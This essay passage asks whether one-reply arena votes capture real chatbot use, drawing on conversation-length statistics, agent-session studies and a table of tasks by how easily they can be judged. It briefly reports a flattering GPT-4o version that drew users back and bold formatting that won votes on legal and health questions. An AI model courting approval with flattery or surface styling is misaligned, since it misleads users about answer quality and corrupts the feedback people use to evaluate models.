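If people usually asked one question and left, a vote after one reply would at least cover the whole conversation. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) collected a million conversations by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their chats published. The conversations averaged about 2.5 turns. About 41% had more than one turn, and 3.7% had more than ten.

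The other 59% of conversations ended after one turn. Because conversations averaged 2.5 turns, these accounted for only about 23% of all turns, and more than three quarters took place in longer conversations.

These logs end in May 2024, and writing help dominated them. *Commercial conversations in ChatGPT more than doubled in a year* has newer figures, from an analysis of 7.5 million US conversations by Profound, a company that sells marketing services. It found that conversations became shorter between June 2025 and June 2026, and suggests that better models now do in one answer what used to take several. A change in who uses ChatGPT, or what they use it for, could also have shortened them.

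Other records describe different groups. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collects conversations that people chose to share publicly, so it probably favours long and interesting ones. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) covers customer-service agents in commercial use. *PersonaForge* (Lv, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses 16,000 agent sessions, half of them from one company's internal logs.

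| Source | Kind of use | Typical length | Share with one turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Free chatbot, 2023–24 | Average 2.5 turns | 59% |
| Profound | ChatGPT, June 2026 | Average 2.2 to 2.4 | 53% to 63% |
| Yan and colleagues | Publicly shared chats, 2023–25 | Average 4.6, median 2 | At most half |
| *Screen Before You Serve* | Customer service | Median 3 | 24% |
| Lv and colleagues | Agents | Median 10, where there was more than one | 24% |

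Yan and colleagues list a later, larger release of WildChat that averages only 1.6 turns per conversation. But its user messages are nearly seven times as long as those in the earlier release, so the service may have attracted different users.

A single exchange is therefore a reasonable model of about half of ordinary chats, but a poor model of work with agents. Lv and colleagues found that users explicitly corrected the agent in 39% of the longer agent sessions. Even in ordinary chat, users tend to react after most arena votes would have been cast. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) found that feedback to the model came, on average, at about the third turn in an older collection of a million conversations.

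A long conversation also can't be judged from a single message. In *The Prompt Is Not the Query*, Tannenbaum (2026) examined more than 8,000 conversations with at least two turns. In nearly half, the user had stated something earlier, such as a budget, that the last message did not repeat. Someone who asks for a laptop under $900 and ends with "Which is better?" still expects the chatbot to take the budget into account.

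Those later turns seem to matter most on long tasks. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports Anthropic's estimates of Claude's success rate. On requests sent by software, where Claude usually gets only one attempt, the rate fell below 50% for tasks that would take a person about 3.5 hours. In the chat app, it would fall below 50% only for tasks of about 19 hours. Anthropic attributes the difference to users correcting Claude as they go, though people may also bring different tasks to the app.

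The number of turns in a conversation is a poor measure of how much the user has to check. According to Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), a typical chat that produces a blog post or article takes 13 rounds, while a typical session that produces one in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, has a single human prompt. The agent's user writes less but still has a whole article to check. A short conversation also doesn't mean that the answer was good, because people may leave after one reply when they believe a wrong answer or give up.

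### Do bad models lose their users anyway?

Defenders of quick votes can argue that the votes' mistakes correct themselves, because if a model wins votes but disappoints its users, they will leave and the developer will have to improve it.

Some evidence fits this argument. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026), as described in PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening*, found that people who had used Claude for at least six months succeeded more often than newer users, even after controlling for the task, the model and the country. This may be because people for whom Claude worked badly had stopped using it, or because people learn how to ask. The finding is consistent with both explanations, and no published study appears to test directly whether a chatbot's errors drive its users away.

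This correction is probably weak. Users can't leave over a mistake they never notice, and the flattering version of GPT-4o brought more people back each day. If companies were losing many users over false claims, most would presumably be making their models more factual, but Arena found steady progress only at OpenAI.

First impressions are also slow to correct, because someone can use a model for months before encountering a rare but serious mistake. By then the developer may well have released a new model, and the user's experience with the old one will be little help in judging the new one.

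### Sorting tasks

Whether a first impression is enough depends more on the kind of task than on the length of the conversation. In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), conversations about health and personal care averaged 3.1 turns and those about creative ideas averaged 2.9. Yet a reader can judge a list of party themes far more easily than advice about a rash.

For some tasks, people lose very little by choosing the weaker model. In a small test from 2024, Chiang and colleagues had an AI judge compare GPT-4 with Llama-2-70B on 30 prompts from each of several topics. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on game programming but only 53% on film recommendations.

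Law and medicine are at the other extreme. In Arena's fact-checks, models were least accurate on legal and government questions, though the differences between fields were slight. On Compar:IA, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 44% higher odds of winning on legal topics and 36% on health, compared with 22% over all topics. The estimates for single subjects are imprecise, so these differences could be due to chance. But voters who can't judge the substance of a legal answer may well rely more on how it looks.

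People may also be least likely to ask a second question about health or law. Profound classified about half of the conversations in these fields as informational, and 63% of informational conversations had only one turn, the highest share of any type.

| Task | What a reader can judge at once | What takes longer | Is a quick vote enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the tone of a message | Whether it sounds right | How the recipient takes it | Usually |
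| Drafting from facts the user supplies | Clarity, length, missing points | Very little | Usually |
| Brainstorming | Variety, whether an idea appeals | Whether the idea works | Yes, for choosing what to try |
| A simple web page | Whether it runs and looks right | How it copes with real customers | Often, for a first version |
| Software that others depend on | Whether the explanation is clear | Hidden bugs, the cost of later changes | No |
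| Research | Structure, whether there are sources | Whether the sources support the claims, what is missing | Only if the voter opens the sources |
| Medical or legal advice | Clarity, kindness | Whether it was right or necessary | No |

A single request can fall into more than one row. A tenant can tell in a few seconds which of two emails to a landlord is more polite, but if one of them cites a law, someone needs to look up the law.

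OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* lists practical guidance, writing and information-seeking as the leading uses of ChatGPT. Readers can judge much of the writing for themselves, but guidance and information more often contain claims they would have to check.

Votes can still help with the tasks in the lower rows by reducing the number of models to test. A law office could use a leaderboard to rule out models hundreds of points behind, then test the remaining few on old cases whose correct handling it already knows. It would need more than a dozen cases. If one model makes a serious mistake in 5% of cases and another in 20%, they would make about one and two mistakes respectively in a dozen cases, a difference that could easily be luck. In fifty cases, they would make about three and ten.
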